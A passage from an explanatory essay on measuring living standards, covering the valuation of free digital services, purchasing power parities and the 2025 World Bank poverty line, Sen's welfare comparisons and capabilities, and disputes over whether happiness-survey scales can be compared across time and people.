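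The value also depends on what else people are allowed to keep. Someone might give up one search engine for a few dollars if they could use another, but demand thousands to give up all of them. Adding up the values of individual search engines would therefore greatly understate the value of search.

Social pressure can also inflate the survey's estimate of an app's benefit. Suppose each of the thirty pupils in a class would want $50 to leave an app while the others stayed, because classmates arrange everything there. They might all be happier if nobody used it, but the survey would still record a benefit of $1,500. A company rewarded for scoring well on this measure could raise its score by making its app harder to leave.

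Reinsdorf and Schreyer agree that free services benefit people, but they want to keep those benefits out of official price indexes. They point out that there is no agreed way to estimate the missing prices and worry that including them would make an index less transparent and credible. They also think it would be hard to justify counting free apps while leaving out unpaid child care, gardening and longer lives. They think a central bank needs an index of the prices that people actually pay.

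They make an exception for free services that replace paid ones. When people switch from landline calls to free internet calls, statisticians can treat both as the same service, much as Nordhaus did with different sources of light, and record the fall in price to zero. Reinsdorf and Schreyer count only such replacements, quality improvements and wider choice. Using average spending patterns in OECD countries in 2015, they estimate that problems with digital products made measured consumer inflation at most 0.44 percentage points a year too high.

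Reinsdorf and Schreyer's case is persuasive for an index that guides interest rates. It is less persuasive when real income is used to judge how well people live, and they themselves support broader measures of welfare alongside GDP. An optimiser rewarded only for raising GDP would have an incentive to charge for services that used to be free.

### Living without the product

Economists can value a new good only by comparing it with familiar goods and observing the choices of people who could still do without it. Hausman notes that his calculation works as long as the older products stay available at their previous prices, but that serious complications arise when they disappear.

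The first people to use search engines could still turn to printed directories and paper maps, so they gained the advantage of searching online over using those. Someone who gave up search engines today would find that many of the alternatives have gone and that other people expect them to look things up online. A survey today therefore measures how much people now depend on search, which may be far more than the first users gained from it.

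The Sears catalogue game works because today's shoppers know both steak and video recorders. A shopper in 1893 could not have said what a video recorder was worth. Cars are even harder to value because, as Bresnahan and Gordon point out, much of their value depended on roads, petrol stations and a new pattern of housing. A family in a suburb with no buses might want compensation equal to most of its income for giving up its car, but if cars had never been invented, the family would probably not be living there.

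## Comparing living standards across very different societies

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare people living at the same time in countries that sell different goods. A farm worker in Thailand may live mostly on rice, and one in Ethiopia on teff, a grain. Deaton and Heston (2010) point out in *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts* that few Ethiopian markets sell rice and no Thai market sells teff, so nobody can directly compare what the two workers pay for food.

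Market exchange rates understate what incomes in poor countries can buy, because haircuts and other services that cannot cross borders are much cheaper there. Economists therefore convert incomes with purchasing power parities (PPPs), which are exchange rates set so that a given sum buys a comparable bundle in two countries. If a bundle costs $10 in the United States and 150 rupees in India, the PPP is 15 rupees to the dollar. Dividing Indian incomes in rupees by 15 converts them to "international dollars".

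### Building a purchasing power parity

PPPs come from the International Comparison Program, which the World Bank coordinates. In its 2005 round, which Deaton and Heston helped to oversee, statisticians collected prices in 146 countries. They divided GDP into 128 "basic headings", such as rice or major household appliances, the most detailed categories for which countries record spending. Under each heading they described products precisely enough for price collectors everywhere to find the same item, such as a 100-gram tin or jar of Nescafé Classic.

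For each heading, the statisticians average the price ratios of individual products. They have no spending figures at this level, so a product that hardly anyone buys counts as much as a staple. Deaton and Heston illustrate the problem with two neighbouring countries. In the first, rice and wheat cost the same. In the second, nearly everyone eats rice, and a few specialist shops in the capital sell wheat at four times the price. If rice costs 1 in both countries, the geometric mean of the two prices is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so cereals appear twice as expensive in the second country even though almost nobody there pays more.

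Leaving out wheat would give a better answer here, but it would leave no common good for comparing rice and teff. The program's regression would then compare them through a third country that sells both grains. It would multiply the ratio of Thai to third-country rice prices by the ratio of third-country to Ethiopian teff prices. Deaton and Heston call the result arbitrary because it depends entirely on prices that neither worker pays.

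Stricter product descriptions can make this worse. In earlier rounds, price collectors had often matched poor-quality goods in poor countries with better goods in rich ones, which made poor countries look cheaper and richer than they were. The 2005 descriptions reduced that error, but collectors then had to price goods that few local people buy. To link Africa with other regions, collectors in Cameroon priced frozen peeled shrimps, Bordeaux wine and a front-loading washing machine. Based on these linking prices alone, Cameroon was more expensive than Hong Kong. That may be true for a Hong Kong businessman posted to Cameroon, but it is a poor guide to what most Cameroonians pay to live.

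### Consistency across many countries

Once each heading has a price ratio, a statistician can calculate a Fisher index for any two countries, using their spending on each heading as weights. But the indexes for different pairs of countries are generally inconsistent with each other. Suppose the indexes show that prices in country B are twice those in country A, and prices in country C are twice those in B. Prices in C should then be four times those in A, but comparing A and C directly might give five.

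GEKS, which statisticians also use for supermarket data, averages over all the routes. Prices in C become ∛(5 × 5 × 4) = 4.64 times those in A. Prices in B become ∛(2 × 2 × 2.5) = 2.15 times those in A, and prices in C are also 2.15 times those in B. The three figures now agree, since 2.15 × 2.15 is 4.64, allowing for rounding. But prices and spending in C have moved the comparison between A and B from 2 to 2.15. If C left the program, that comparison would return to 2, although nothing had changed in A or B.

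Matthijs van Veelen proved in 2002 that no method meeting a few other mild requirements can be consistent across all countries while keeping the comparison between any two countries independent of the others.

The main alternative is the Geary-Khamis method, which values every country's output at one set of world prices. Each world price is an average of national prices, weighted by the quantity each country buys. The parts of GDP then add up to the total, which GEKS does not guarantee. The Penn World Table, a dataset widely used in research on growth, long relied on Geary-Khamis for that reason. But rich countries buy more of most things, so the world prices resemble theirs. If a poor country produces 50 units of food and 50 haircuts, each at a price of 1, its output is worth 100 units of food at its own prices. If a haircut costs as much as ten units of food at world prices, the same output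 is worth 550. This is the Gerschenkron effect again, caused here by using a rich country's prices rather than an old year's prices.

Deaton and Heston applied several formulas to the 2005 data. The last three columns show how much local currency is equivalent to a dollar, so a lower figure means a higher estimated income.

| Country | Laspeyres ÷ Paasche | Fisher | GEKS | Geary-Khamis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
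| Canada | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| India | 1.61 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| China | 1.66 | 3.13 | 3.06 | 2.94 |
| Nigeria | 1.78 | 54.8 | 57.4 | 54.4 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 5.11 | 8.16 | 9.07 | 6.39 |
| Tajikistan | 9.62 | 0.457 | 0.542 | 0.296 |

The choice between the Geary-Khamis and GEKS methods makes little difference for Canada, but for Tajikistan, Geary-Khamis gives an income 1.8 times as high as GEKS does. Tajikistan's official PPP, 0.744, was higher than the PPP from either method and so implies a lower income, with the Geary-Khamis estimate 2.5 times as high as the official one. Deaton and Heston doubt that the data can support some of these comparisons.

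### China's income in 2005

The 2005 round cut the World Bank's estimate of China's GDP per head in that year by 40 percent, from $6,757 to $4,088. India's fell by 36 percent, from $3,452 to $2,222. Neither country had become poorer. China's earlier figures rested on partial price data because it had never taken part in a full round, and India had last taken part in 1985.

The new figures also had weaknesses. China collected its prices in eleven cities and their surroundings, where prices were higher than in most of the countryside. Correcting for this lowers China's price level by about 12 percent, according to Deaton and Heston. The program had also kept the results within each region fixed when it linked the regions. Calculating PPPs for all countries in one step lowers China's price level by another 12 percent. The two corrections would reverse about half of the cut.

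Much of the rest probably came from government services, which have no market price. In earlier rounds, statisticians assumed that a health worker produces as much in a poor country as in a rich one, though government health workers in Hong Kong earned 120 times as much as those in Laos. In 2005, they adjusted output in Asia for capital per worker, which lowered the estimate of China's government services per head from 55 to 24 percent of Hong Kong's level. The old assumption was implausible, but Deaton and Heston say the new adjustment involves a good deal of guesswork.

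The whole revision came from changes in measurement, since the definition of income had not changed, but better price data accounted for only part of it. The 2011 round changed the results again, by enough that Deaton and Aten (2014) wrote *Trying to Understand the PPPs in ICP 2011* to explain the difference.

### The 2025 poverty line

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 a day in 2017 prices to $3.00 in 2021 prices. Its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) reports that the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million. Unlike the cut to China's income, this increase reflected both new measurements and a new standard.

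The World Bank bases its international poverty line on the lines that 23 low-income countries set for themselves. It converts these lines into international dollars and takes the median. In 2025 the median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04 a day, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) goes through the steps separately, with estimates of how many people were poor in 2024.

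| Poverty line per day | What has changed | People below it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.15 | Nothing: old line and old income data | 692 million |
| $2.38 | US inflation since 2017; new income data | 540 million |
| $2.46 | New PPPs also applied to the line | – |
| $3.00 | New national poverty lines | 817 million |

The fall from 692 to 540 million comes from changes in measurement. A better survey in India recorded more consumption, and the new PPPs showed lower living costs in poor countries than the old ones. The rise from 540 to 817 million comes almost entirely from the higher standard, because new national lines account for 54 of the 62 cents by which the poverty line rose beyond inflation.

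The World Bank disputes that description, saying that the new lines "do not reflect rising ambitions" and that they mostly measure the cost of basic needs more accurately. *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025) explains that many countries had introduced more thorough surveys, which recorded more consumption, and had then raised their poverty lines to match. Mali's line, for example, rose from $1.95 to $3.41.

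This defence works for Mali, where measured consumption and the poverty line rose together. It works less well for a country that kept its old survey, where the international line rose but measured consumption did not. More people there count as poor, even though the data on them are no better.

The median is also fragile because many of the 23 national lines cluster near either $2.00 or $3.40. If a few countries moved from one cluster to the other, the global poverty line could change substantially.

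*Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (Michailis Moatsos, The India Forum, 2025) gives three World Bank estimates of the share of Indians in extreme poverty in 2011. The estimate is 22.8 percent with the 2011 PPPs, 16.2 percent with the 2017 PPPs and 27.1 percent with the 2021 PPPs, each used with its own poverty line. The Bank has since raised its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty worldwide in 2024 to 839 million, after adding new data for Nigeria and changing its method for countries without surveys. It expects the next round of PPPs in 2027, along with revisions to the 2021 PPPs.

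### Richer by whose tastes?

Better data would settle some of these disputes, but a comparison can lack a single answer even when every price, purchase and preference is known. For example, one country might prefer rice and another teff. Each spends four-fifths of its money on its favourite grain and the rest on the other, whatever the prices.

| | Rice country | Teff country |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 100 |
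| Price of rice | 1 | 4 |
| Price of teff | 4 | 1 |
| Rice bought | 80 | 5 |
| Teff bought | 5 | 80 |

When spending shares are fixed like this, the cost-of-living index is the product of the price ratios, each raised to the power of its spending share. For someone from the rice country, living in the teff country costs 4^0.8 × (1/4)^0.2 ≈ 2.3 times as much. The rice country is therefore 2.3 times as rich as the teff country by rice-country tastes, and the same calculation makes the teff country 2.3 times as rich by teff-country tastes. The Fisher index makes the two price levels equal, and therefore the two incomes as well.

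If everyone's income in the teff country doubles, the country becomes twice as rich as the rice country by the Fisher index. It is 4.6 times as rich by the teff country's tastes, but still 13 percent poorer by the rice country's.

In the food-and-computers example, we could have chosen one figure from the range if we had known people's tastes. Here the tastes are already known to us, homothetic and unchanging, and the only missing assumption is that both countries share them. Deaton and Heston reject that assumption for the real world. North and South Indians, for instance, eat very different food even where relative prices are similar. Deaton and Heston therefore treat PPPs as statistical averages of prices and do not claim that PPPs measure welfare.

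In *Poverty and Economic Development* (1975), Amartya Sen found a real case in which two societies each looked at least as well off as the other. He used survey data from the early 1960s on rural Bengal, where people ate rice, and rural Gujarat, where they ate more millet and wheat. At local prices, the average person in each region could afford what the average person in the other consumed, but preferred their own food.

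Sen then converted the food into calories. The Gujarati could still afford as many calories as the Bengali by eating Gujarati food, but the Bengali could not match the Gujarati's intake by eating rice. Bengal was therefore poorer by this measure, which the ordinary comparison had not shown. Like the price of a lumen-hour, this calculation replaces products with a service that both sides want. It also requires judging that calories matter more than the pleasure of eating rice.

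Sen reviewed the underlying theory in a 1979 survey, *The Welfare Basis of Real Income Comparisons*. If people could have bought another society's basket of goods but chose their own, they are better off with their own, judged by their own tastes. This test doesn't show how much better off they are. *Beyond GDP*, a later review of alternatives to national income, notes that most of the literature Sen surveyed likewise establishes only whether welfare rose or fell.

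Even the direction of a change in living standards is reliable only for a typical person, because total income can rise while the poor become worse off. In his 1975 lecture, Sen proposed treating rice eaten by a poor person as a different good from rice eaten by a rich one. He multiplied each price by the buyer's rank in the income distribution, so that the poorest person's consumption received the greatest weight. This makes the comparison sensitive to inequality, but the statistician has to choose the weights because fairness has no market price.

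### Climate, disease and other conditions

A cost-of-living index also depends on what it holds constant besides tastes. The economist Robert Pollak developed the distinction between conditional and unconditional indexes in *The Theory of the Cost-of-Living Index*. A conditional index changes only prices and holds circumstances such as climate and public health fixed, while an unconditional index changes those circumstances too.

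Deaton and Heston imagine that every price is the same in Moscow and in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. A family that lives on 100 in Ouagadougou might need another 30 for heating and winter coats to be as comfortable in Moscow. The conditional index, which compares only prices, would then be 1, and the unconditional index, which also counts the extra spending the colder climate requires, would be 1.3.

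The National Research Council panel found strong arguments for measuring American consumer prices with a conditional index, which holds the environment and public goods fixed. It added that measuring their effects would mostly require techniques that do not yet exist. Holding them fixed makes little difference to monthly inflation, since sewers and vaccines hardly change from one month to the next. But they have changed enormously since 1850, so a conditional index over that period leaves out much of the improvement in people's lives.

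The choice of conditions can also make a comparison absurd. Deaton and Heston note that a worldwide index with one reference climate might compare living costs in Congo and Ghana as if both had Russian winters.

### Comparisons across centuries

Historians comparing living standards face differences in tastes, products and conditions all at once. Sen compared India in 1975 with England in 1750, just before the industrial revolution. He judged that the average Indian could not afford what the average Englishman had consumed. The Englishman could not have bought what Indians consumed either, because it included some electricity, rail travel and modern medicine.

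Sen still concluded that India was starting from a lower level than England had, because he thought a little rail transport or aspirin hardly made up for a shortage of food. His evidence on food was indirect, since he relied on records of what the English poor ate. His conclusion also depends on putting nutrition first, and a parent whose child had been saved by a new medicine might weigh the two lists differently.

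No single multiplier can describe the change in living standards since 1900, because some goods have become much cheaper relative to wages and others have not. In *Cornucopia* (2000), the economic historian Brad DeLong compared the working time needed to buy goods from an 1895 mail-order catalogue with the time needed in 2000. At the average American wage, a bicycle fell from 260 hours of work to about 7, while a silver teaspoon rose from 26 hours to 34. A modern wage therefore buys 36 times as many bicycles as an 1895 wage, but only about three-quarters as many silver teaspoons. Someone who took a modern income back to 1900 could have hired servants and eaten very well, but could not have bought penicillin, which had not yet been discovered.

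DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) also gives two series for world GDP per head. Between 1800 and 2000, output per head grew about eightfold in the series that makes no allowance for new goods and more than thirtyfold in the one that does. The difference is a single factor of four, which DeLong based on Nordhaus's work. That factor could easily have been different, because Nordhaus's range for the bias in American prices, 0.5 to 1.4 percent a year, compounds over 192 years to between 2.6 and 14.

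The adjusted series puts average income in 1800 at about $195 a year in 1990 prices, or 53 cents a day. Taken literally, this means the average person lived on roughly half of the original dollar-a-day poverty line, which the World Bank had based on official lines in some of the poorest countries of the 1980s. Gordon's objection about potatoes applies here on a world scale. The adjusted figure may fairly summarize how much people have gained from new goods, but it doesn't show how much food people in 1800 could afford.

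### Basic needs and capabilities

One way to avoid this problem is to price only what people need to survive, rather than everything they consume. In *Absolute Poverty* (2017), the economic historian Robert Allen uses local prices to find the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements. He then adds an allowance for housing, clothing, fuel and other essentials, with more for cold climates. Thai workers can meet the nutritional requirements with rice and Ethiopians with teff, so the comparison doesn't require a price for teff in Thailand.

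Measuring incomes by the number of basic budgets they can buy requires no purchasing power parities (PPPs). Suppose a basic budget costs 20 baht a day in one place and sixpence a day in another, a century earlier. A worker who earns 60 baht a day can buy 3 budgets, and one who earns ninepence a day can buy 1.5, whatever the exchange rate between baht and pence. With this method, Allen found much more poverty than the World Bank did, especially in Asia.

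Moatsos supports the same approach with a test in Europe. Researchers for the European Commission have estimated poverty lines that represent comparable living standards in each EU country. When he replaced these with a single line, taking the median as the World Bank does, the number of people counted as poor fell by 82 percent in Finland and rose by 56 percent in Romania. According to the India Forum article, an expert commission recommended in 2016 that the Bank supplement its own measure with one based on basic needs. The Bank declined, saying it should not tell countries how to define poverty.

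That is a reasonable political worry, but the Bank's method also overrides national definitions when it applies one country's median line to everyone. A more serious limitation is that Allen's measure assumes people can and will eat the cheapest adequate diet. It is also of little use for people well above the minimum. A person with 200 basic budgets is not obviously twice as well off as someone with 100, since neither spends much on basic needs.

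Sen (1979) argued in *Equality of What?* that what matters is what people are able to do, rather than their goods or their satisfaction. He called these abilities basic capabilities, and his examples include moving about, meeting nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. A disabled person may need more income than others to get around, so equal incomes can leave people with unequal capabilities.

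Capabilities, meaning what people are able to do, are suited to comparing very different societies because the same ability can require different goods in each. Keeping in touch with relatives once required a walk across the village and may now require a phone. A capability measure counts the phone as progress only to the extent that people can do more than before. Real income would count the phone at its price whether or not people could do more.

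The capability approach assumes that some abilities are worth having in every society, and someone has to decide which ones. It gives a clear ranking when one society does better on every chosen ability. If people in one society are healthier and people in the other are freer to travel, the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. An optimiser set to raise a weighted score would focus on whichever ability added the most to the score for the resources used.

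### Survival, height and calories

Child deaths, height and food intake in calories can be compared across centuries without a price index, because the units stay the same. Historians can find such evidence in burial registers, skeletons and army records for periods that left few usable prices.

Each of these measures still needs interpretation. Adult height depends partly on genes, and it reflects disease and heavy work in childhood as well as diet. People who do hard physical labour in the cold need more calories than office workers in the tropics.

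Averages can also hide a disaster, as Sen showed with the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between 1.5 and 3 million people. Bengal had 8.9 million tons of rice available that year, compared with 8.0 million in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime inflation had raised food prices far more than the wages of many rural workers. In the district of Birbhum, an unskilled labourer's wage in May 1943 bought only 24 percent as much rice as it had in December 1941. Sen concluded that officials failed to act partly because they believed, based on the figures for food per head, that a famine was impossible.

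Survival rates would have shown what those averages missed. They are among the most dependable measures for comparing distant societies, because nearly everyone wants to stay alive and see their children grow up, whatever else they value. But they only distinguish societies where many people die early from those where few do. Two rich countries where almost every child survives may still differ greatly in how people live, so researchers often compare such countries by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives.

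## Happiness scores across decades and countries

Interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked Americans since 1972 whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Respondents to the Eurobarometer, a survey of European countries, chose from four answers, from "very satisfied" with life to "not at all satisfied". Pollsters also use the Cantril ladder, which the researcher Hadley Cantril put to Americans in 1959. People imagine a ladder whose bottom step, 0, is the worst possible life for them and whose top step, 10, is the best, and say which step they stand on now.

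Questions about life satisfaction avoid the problem of missing prices in comparisons of income across countries, because a researcher can ask a Thai worker how life is going without needing a price for teff in Thailand. Governments already use the answers. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, report that 85 percent of the OECD countries with a national framework for measuring well-being include life satisfaction in it. The British Treasury encourages officials to assess the costs and benefits of policies by their effect on life satisfaction.

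### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin compared happiness surveys with incomes. He found that at any one time, richer people in a country report more happiness than poorer people, but that the country's average score hardly changes as it grows richer over the decades. He concluded that raising everyone's income does not make everyone happier.

Prati and Senik compiled Americans' answers to the ladder question from 1959 to 2008, a period in which GDP per person almost tripled. In each survey, people also said which step they had stood on five years earlier.

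| Year | Life now | Life five years earlier, as remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 6.58 | 5.89 |
| 1964 | 6.81 | 5.92 |
| 1974 | 6.45 | 5.45 |
| 1989 | 6.44 | 5.96 |
| 2005 | 6.67 | 6.26 |
| 2008 | 7.28 | 6.77 |

The rise at the end is hard to interpret because the figures from 2006 onwards come from a different Gallup survey. None of the three survey series that make up the data has a clear trend.

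The last column contains a second puzzle, which Easterlin also noticed. In every survey, people thought their lives had improved over the previous five years, by 0.74 steps on average. Yet the ratings people gave five years earlier were about as high as the current ones.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008. They used ordered probit, a method that assumes happiness follows a bell curve on a hidden scale and that each answer covers a range of that scale. According to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2018), Stevenson and Wolfers found a strong relation between happiness and economic development, both between countries and within countries over time. The United States was an exception, which they attributed to its large rise in income inequality.

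The dispute continues, partly because the data differ between countries. Average scores have stayed flat in most rich countries and in some fast-growing ones, such as India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in central and eastern Europe. In *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, Clark and Senik (2010) describe the dispute as being about whether the correlation between national growth and happiness is "too small to matter".

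### Adaptation, comparison and rescaling

Economists have three main explanations for flat scores. People may adapt to higher incomes, so their aspirations rise as fast as their achievements. They may compare themselves with others, in which case nobody gains when everyone's income rises together. Or they may feel better but grade their lives more strictly, because their idea of the best possible life has improved. This change in how people use the scale is called rescaling.

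| Explanation | Feelings after everyone's income doubles | What growth achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Rise, then fade | No lasting gain, even for one person who gets richer alone |
| Comparison | Stay level on average | One person can gain, but only at others' expense |
| Rescaling | Rise and stay higher | A lasting gain that the scores do not record |

Prati and Senik express the difference in two equations. Let c be a person's circumstances, c̄ the standard by which they judge them, h the feeling that results, and f the rule by which they turn a feeling into a score:

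score = f(h(c, c̄)) under adaptation or comparison

score = f(h(c), c̄) under rescaling

In the first equation, a higher standard makes people feel worse. In the second, it lowers the score without changing how people feel. Both equations fit the same scores, so a series of scores cannot show which is right.

Even a good natural experiment leaves the question open. Researchers in New Zealand compared winners of a migration lottery with unsuccessful applicants. The winners' real incomes rose substantially, and they rated their position higher than the one they had held before migrating, but they did not report higher well-being. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, though the winners might equally have adapted or begun to compare themselves with New Zealanders.

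### Correcting for a moving scale

Some economists compare rescaling to inflation. A score of 7 may represent different amounts of satisfaction in 1959 and 2008, just as a dollar buys different amounts in those years. Prati and Senik use people's memories as the deflator, because someone who rates the present and the past in one interview presumably uses the same scale for both.

The first step in their calculation compares 1959 with 1964. Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average in 1959, but in 1964 they rated their lives of five years earlier only 5.92. Part of that gap is due to faulty memory. To estimate how much, Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to rate their lives, and two weeks later asked them to recall how their lives had been at the time of the first survey. The recalled ratings averaged 0.12 lower than the original ones, although people can hardly have changed how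 they use the scale in two weeks. Adding 0.12 to 5.92 gives 6.04, so people in 1964 would have given a 6.04 to the lives they had rated 6.58 in 1959.

If the top of the ladder rose while the bottom stayed fixed, each step in 1964 was as large as 6.58/6.04, or 1.09, steps in 1959. The 1964 score of 6.81 then becomes 7.42 on the 1959 scale. If the whole ladder instead moved up by 0.54 steps, the score becomes 7.35.

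Repeating this for each five-year period up to 2008 gives two very different histories from the reported scores. If the ladder stretches, average satisfaction in 2008 was 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about 2.6 times its starting level. If the ladder moves up, average satisfaction roughly doubled.

This is a chained index, so an error repeated in every link accumulates. In the second version, the ladder moves up 5.57 steps over nine links, after a deduction of 0.12 steps per link for people underrating their lives of five years ago. Without the deduction, it would move up about 0.74 steps per link. If people underrate their past lives by 0.74 steps instead, the rescaling disappears.

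Prati and Senik still found a clear rise when they assumed memory errors of up to 0.6. They also have some evidence that the error does not grow with time, because when 557 British people recalled their past income bracket, their average error was the same after two years as after one. But income is a figure on a payslip and may be easier to recall without bias than a feeling, and the American calculation relies on memories five years old. The error also varies by country, and among South Africans it was 0.44 after only two weeks.

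The strongest evidence for the method is that corrected satisfaction fell in bad years. If people simply believed that life always gets better, the correction would always push satisfaction up. In France, reported satisfaction in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, was among the highest on record, but the corrected series fell. In Ukraine, the average score was the same in 2023, during the war, as in 2018. But Ukrainians in 2023 remembered 2018 as much better than they had rated it at the time, so the corrected figure fell by almost two steps.

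In a British panel, people's own view of whether life had improved over the past year also correlated more strongly with changes in the two corrected scores (0.53 and 0.60) than with changes in the ordinary score (0.34). These higher correlations are weaker evidence for the corrected scores than they seem, because people answered the question about improvement in the same interview in which they recalled the previous year, so a false memory would affect both answers.

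The Financial Times' *The shrinking arguments for degrowth* (2026) appears to refer to this study when it cites research in which life satisfaction kept rising with GDP per person, even in countries as rich as the United States. Prati and Senik claim less than that, since their long series covers only the United States and they say they have not shown that rescaling is the true process. The same answers also fit Easterlin's explanation that people may recall their old income and judge it by their current aspirations, without remembering how they felt.

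Prati and Senik consider both extremes implausible, because the reported scores are right only if people never change how they use the scale, and the corrected scores are right only if people never adapt to better conditions. They expect that happiness rose but less than doubled. This is a good reason to doubt the paradox, though it is a poor basis for any particular figure.

### Stretching the scale can reverse a ranking

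All the calculations so far treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. Bond and Lang, in a 2014 version of their paper, object that nothing in the answers supports this. A person says "very happy" when their happiness passes some threshold, so the answer shows only which range they are in. Suppose the thresholds between three answers lie at 0 and 1 on some scale x. If we replace x with eˣ, the thresholds become 1 and about 2.72, and every person still gives the same answer. The order of people from least to most happy also stays the same, but the distances between them change, and averages depend on those distances.

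Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in two groups. Group A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so it is less happy on average but more varied. Now measure happiness as exp(cx), where a larger c stretches the top of the scale more. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

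Group B has the higher average when 0.8c + 1.125c² is greater than c + 0.5c². This simplifies to 0.625c > 0.2, or c > 0.32.

| c | Average of group A | Average of group B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.10 | A |
| 0.32 | 1.45 | 1.45 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.98 | B |
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.86 | B |

At c = 0.32, each unit of the original scale counts for 38 percent more than the unit below it. The ranking reverses because the stretch gives more weight to very happy people, those above 3 on the original scale, who make up about 7 percent of group B and 2 percent of group A.

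If the group with the higher mean also has the larger standard deviation, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead. Bond and Lang conclude that under ordered probit, some stretch will always reverse the ranking of two averages unless the groups' standard deviations are exactly equal.

Bond and Lang tested nine well-known findings and reversed every one. In their ranking of 59 countries, Nigeria comes first when the top of the scale is stretched until happiness is as unevenly distributed as American wealth, and last when the bottom is stretched by the same amount. Sweden moves from 24th to 5th.

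Comparisons of effect sizes are even more sensitive to the assumed distribution of happiness. If it is normal, a one-point rise in unemployment lowers European life satisfaction as much as a 1.73-point rise in inflation. If the top of the scale is stretched modestly (c = 0.375), a one-point rise in either lowers it equally. If the top is stretched until happiness is about as unevenly distributed as American incomes, higher unemployment appears to raise average happiness, though that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

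### How evenly people use the scale

Bond and Lang proved that stretching the happiness scale can reverse a result. Their critics reply that many of the stretches required are implausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, give a test for when changing the numbers attached to the answers can reverse a result. For income, the test is whether higher income reduces the share of people at or below each possible cutoff on the scale. If it does so at every cutoff, no numbering that keeps the answers in order can make the effect of income negative.

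The trend in American happiness fails this test. Between 1973 and 2006, with each doubling of income per person, the share of people who were "very happy" fell by about 3.7 percentage points, but the share who were "not too happy" also fell, by about 1.8 points. If the two gaps between the three answers are equal, average happiness fell slightly. If the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy", average happiness rose. Kaiser and Vendrik concede that such a ratio may be plausible. But neither the fall with equal gaps nor the largest rise possible from changing the numbers assigned to the answers is statistically significant, so these data provide little evidence about the direction of the trend.

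Bond and Lang did find a significant rise in happiness when they stretched the scale strongly enough, because their method also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik object that no survey records this variation. In German data, they found that reversing the effects of standard variables was impossible or implausible in almost every case.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how unevenly people use the scale. British and American respondents rated their lives from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored each person's spacing from 0 (all gaps equal) to 1 (one gap covers the whole range). The average was 0.17, and about 36 percent of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Other methods gave similar or smaller figures, including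 one in which people rated their height on a scale and then reported it in ordinary units.

On the same measure, the answer spacing needed to reverse the American trend scores 0.36, about twice the average. The comparison is rough because the slider task used eleven answers, and Kaiser and Vendrik think people space answers less evenly when there are only three.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. Stretching the response scale could reverse the sign of about 60 percent of them, but only 25 percent if the stretch stayed within the typical range. Among the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions, hardly any statistically significant ones could be reversed this way. The relative sizes of effects were much less secure. For example, the extra income needed to compensate for losing a job varied substantially even with mild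 stretches. Officials rely on such ratios when they weigh the costs and benefits of policies in life satisfaction.

Another defence of happiness scores is that they predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from three countries over four decades. People who gave lower scores were more likely to later leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and the relation was close to a straight line. A single feelings score predicted these actions better than a combined set of economic and social variables.

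This is persuasive evidence that the scores carry information. It does not quite establish that equal steps in score are equal steps in happiness, because it shows a straight-line relationship between the scores and the chance of leaving, and nobody knows whether happiness has the same relationship to the chance of leaving. Bond and Lang had already considered anchoring happiness to an outcome. They warned that the conclusions might depend on the outcome chosen, and asked why one would not study that outcome directly.

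Researchers can also compare medians. Stretching the scale never changes which person is in the middle, so group A's median stays above group B's for any c. Since the mean and median of a bell curve are the same, *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) argues that researchers can keep their earlier estimates and read them as medians. But the middle person in both groups often says "pretty happy", and then only an assumption about the shape of the curve can show which of the two is happier. Medians also don't show how much better off anyone is.

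### Whether two people mean the same by a 7

These replies mostly assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Goff (2022), in *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes*, points out that this amounts to assuming that happiness can be compared between people. Without that assumption, people in one society may report more happiness just because they have lower standards for saying "happy". Bond and Lang tested the assumption wherever the data allowed, supposing that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched one, and rejected it every time.

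Differences in how people use a scale can hide real effects as well as create false ones. Barrington-Leigh (2018), in *A critique of the econometrics of happiness*, argues that an eleven-point scale is demanding to use, and that people with different cognitive abilities use it differently. When he corrected for this in Canadian data, education and income both had larger effects on life satisfaction than in the standard estimates.

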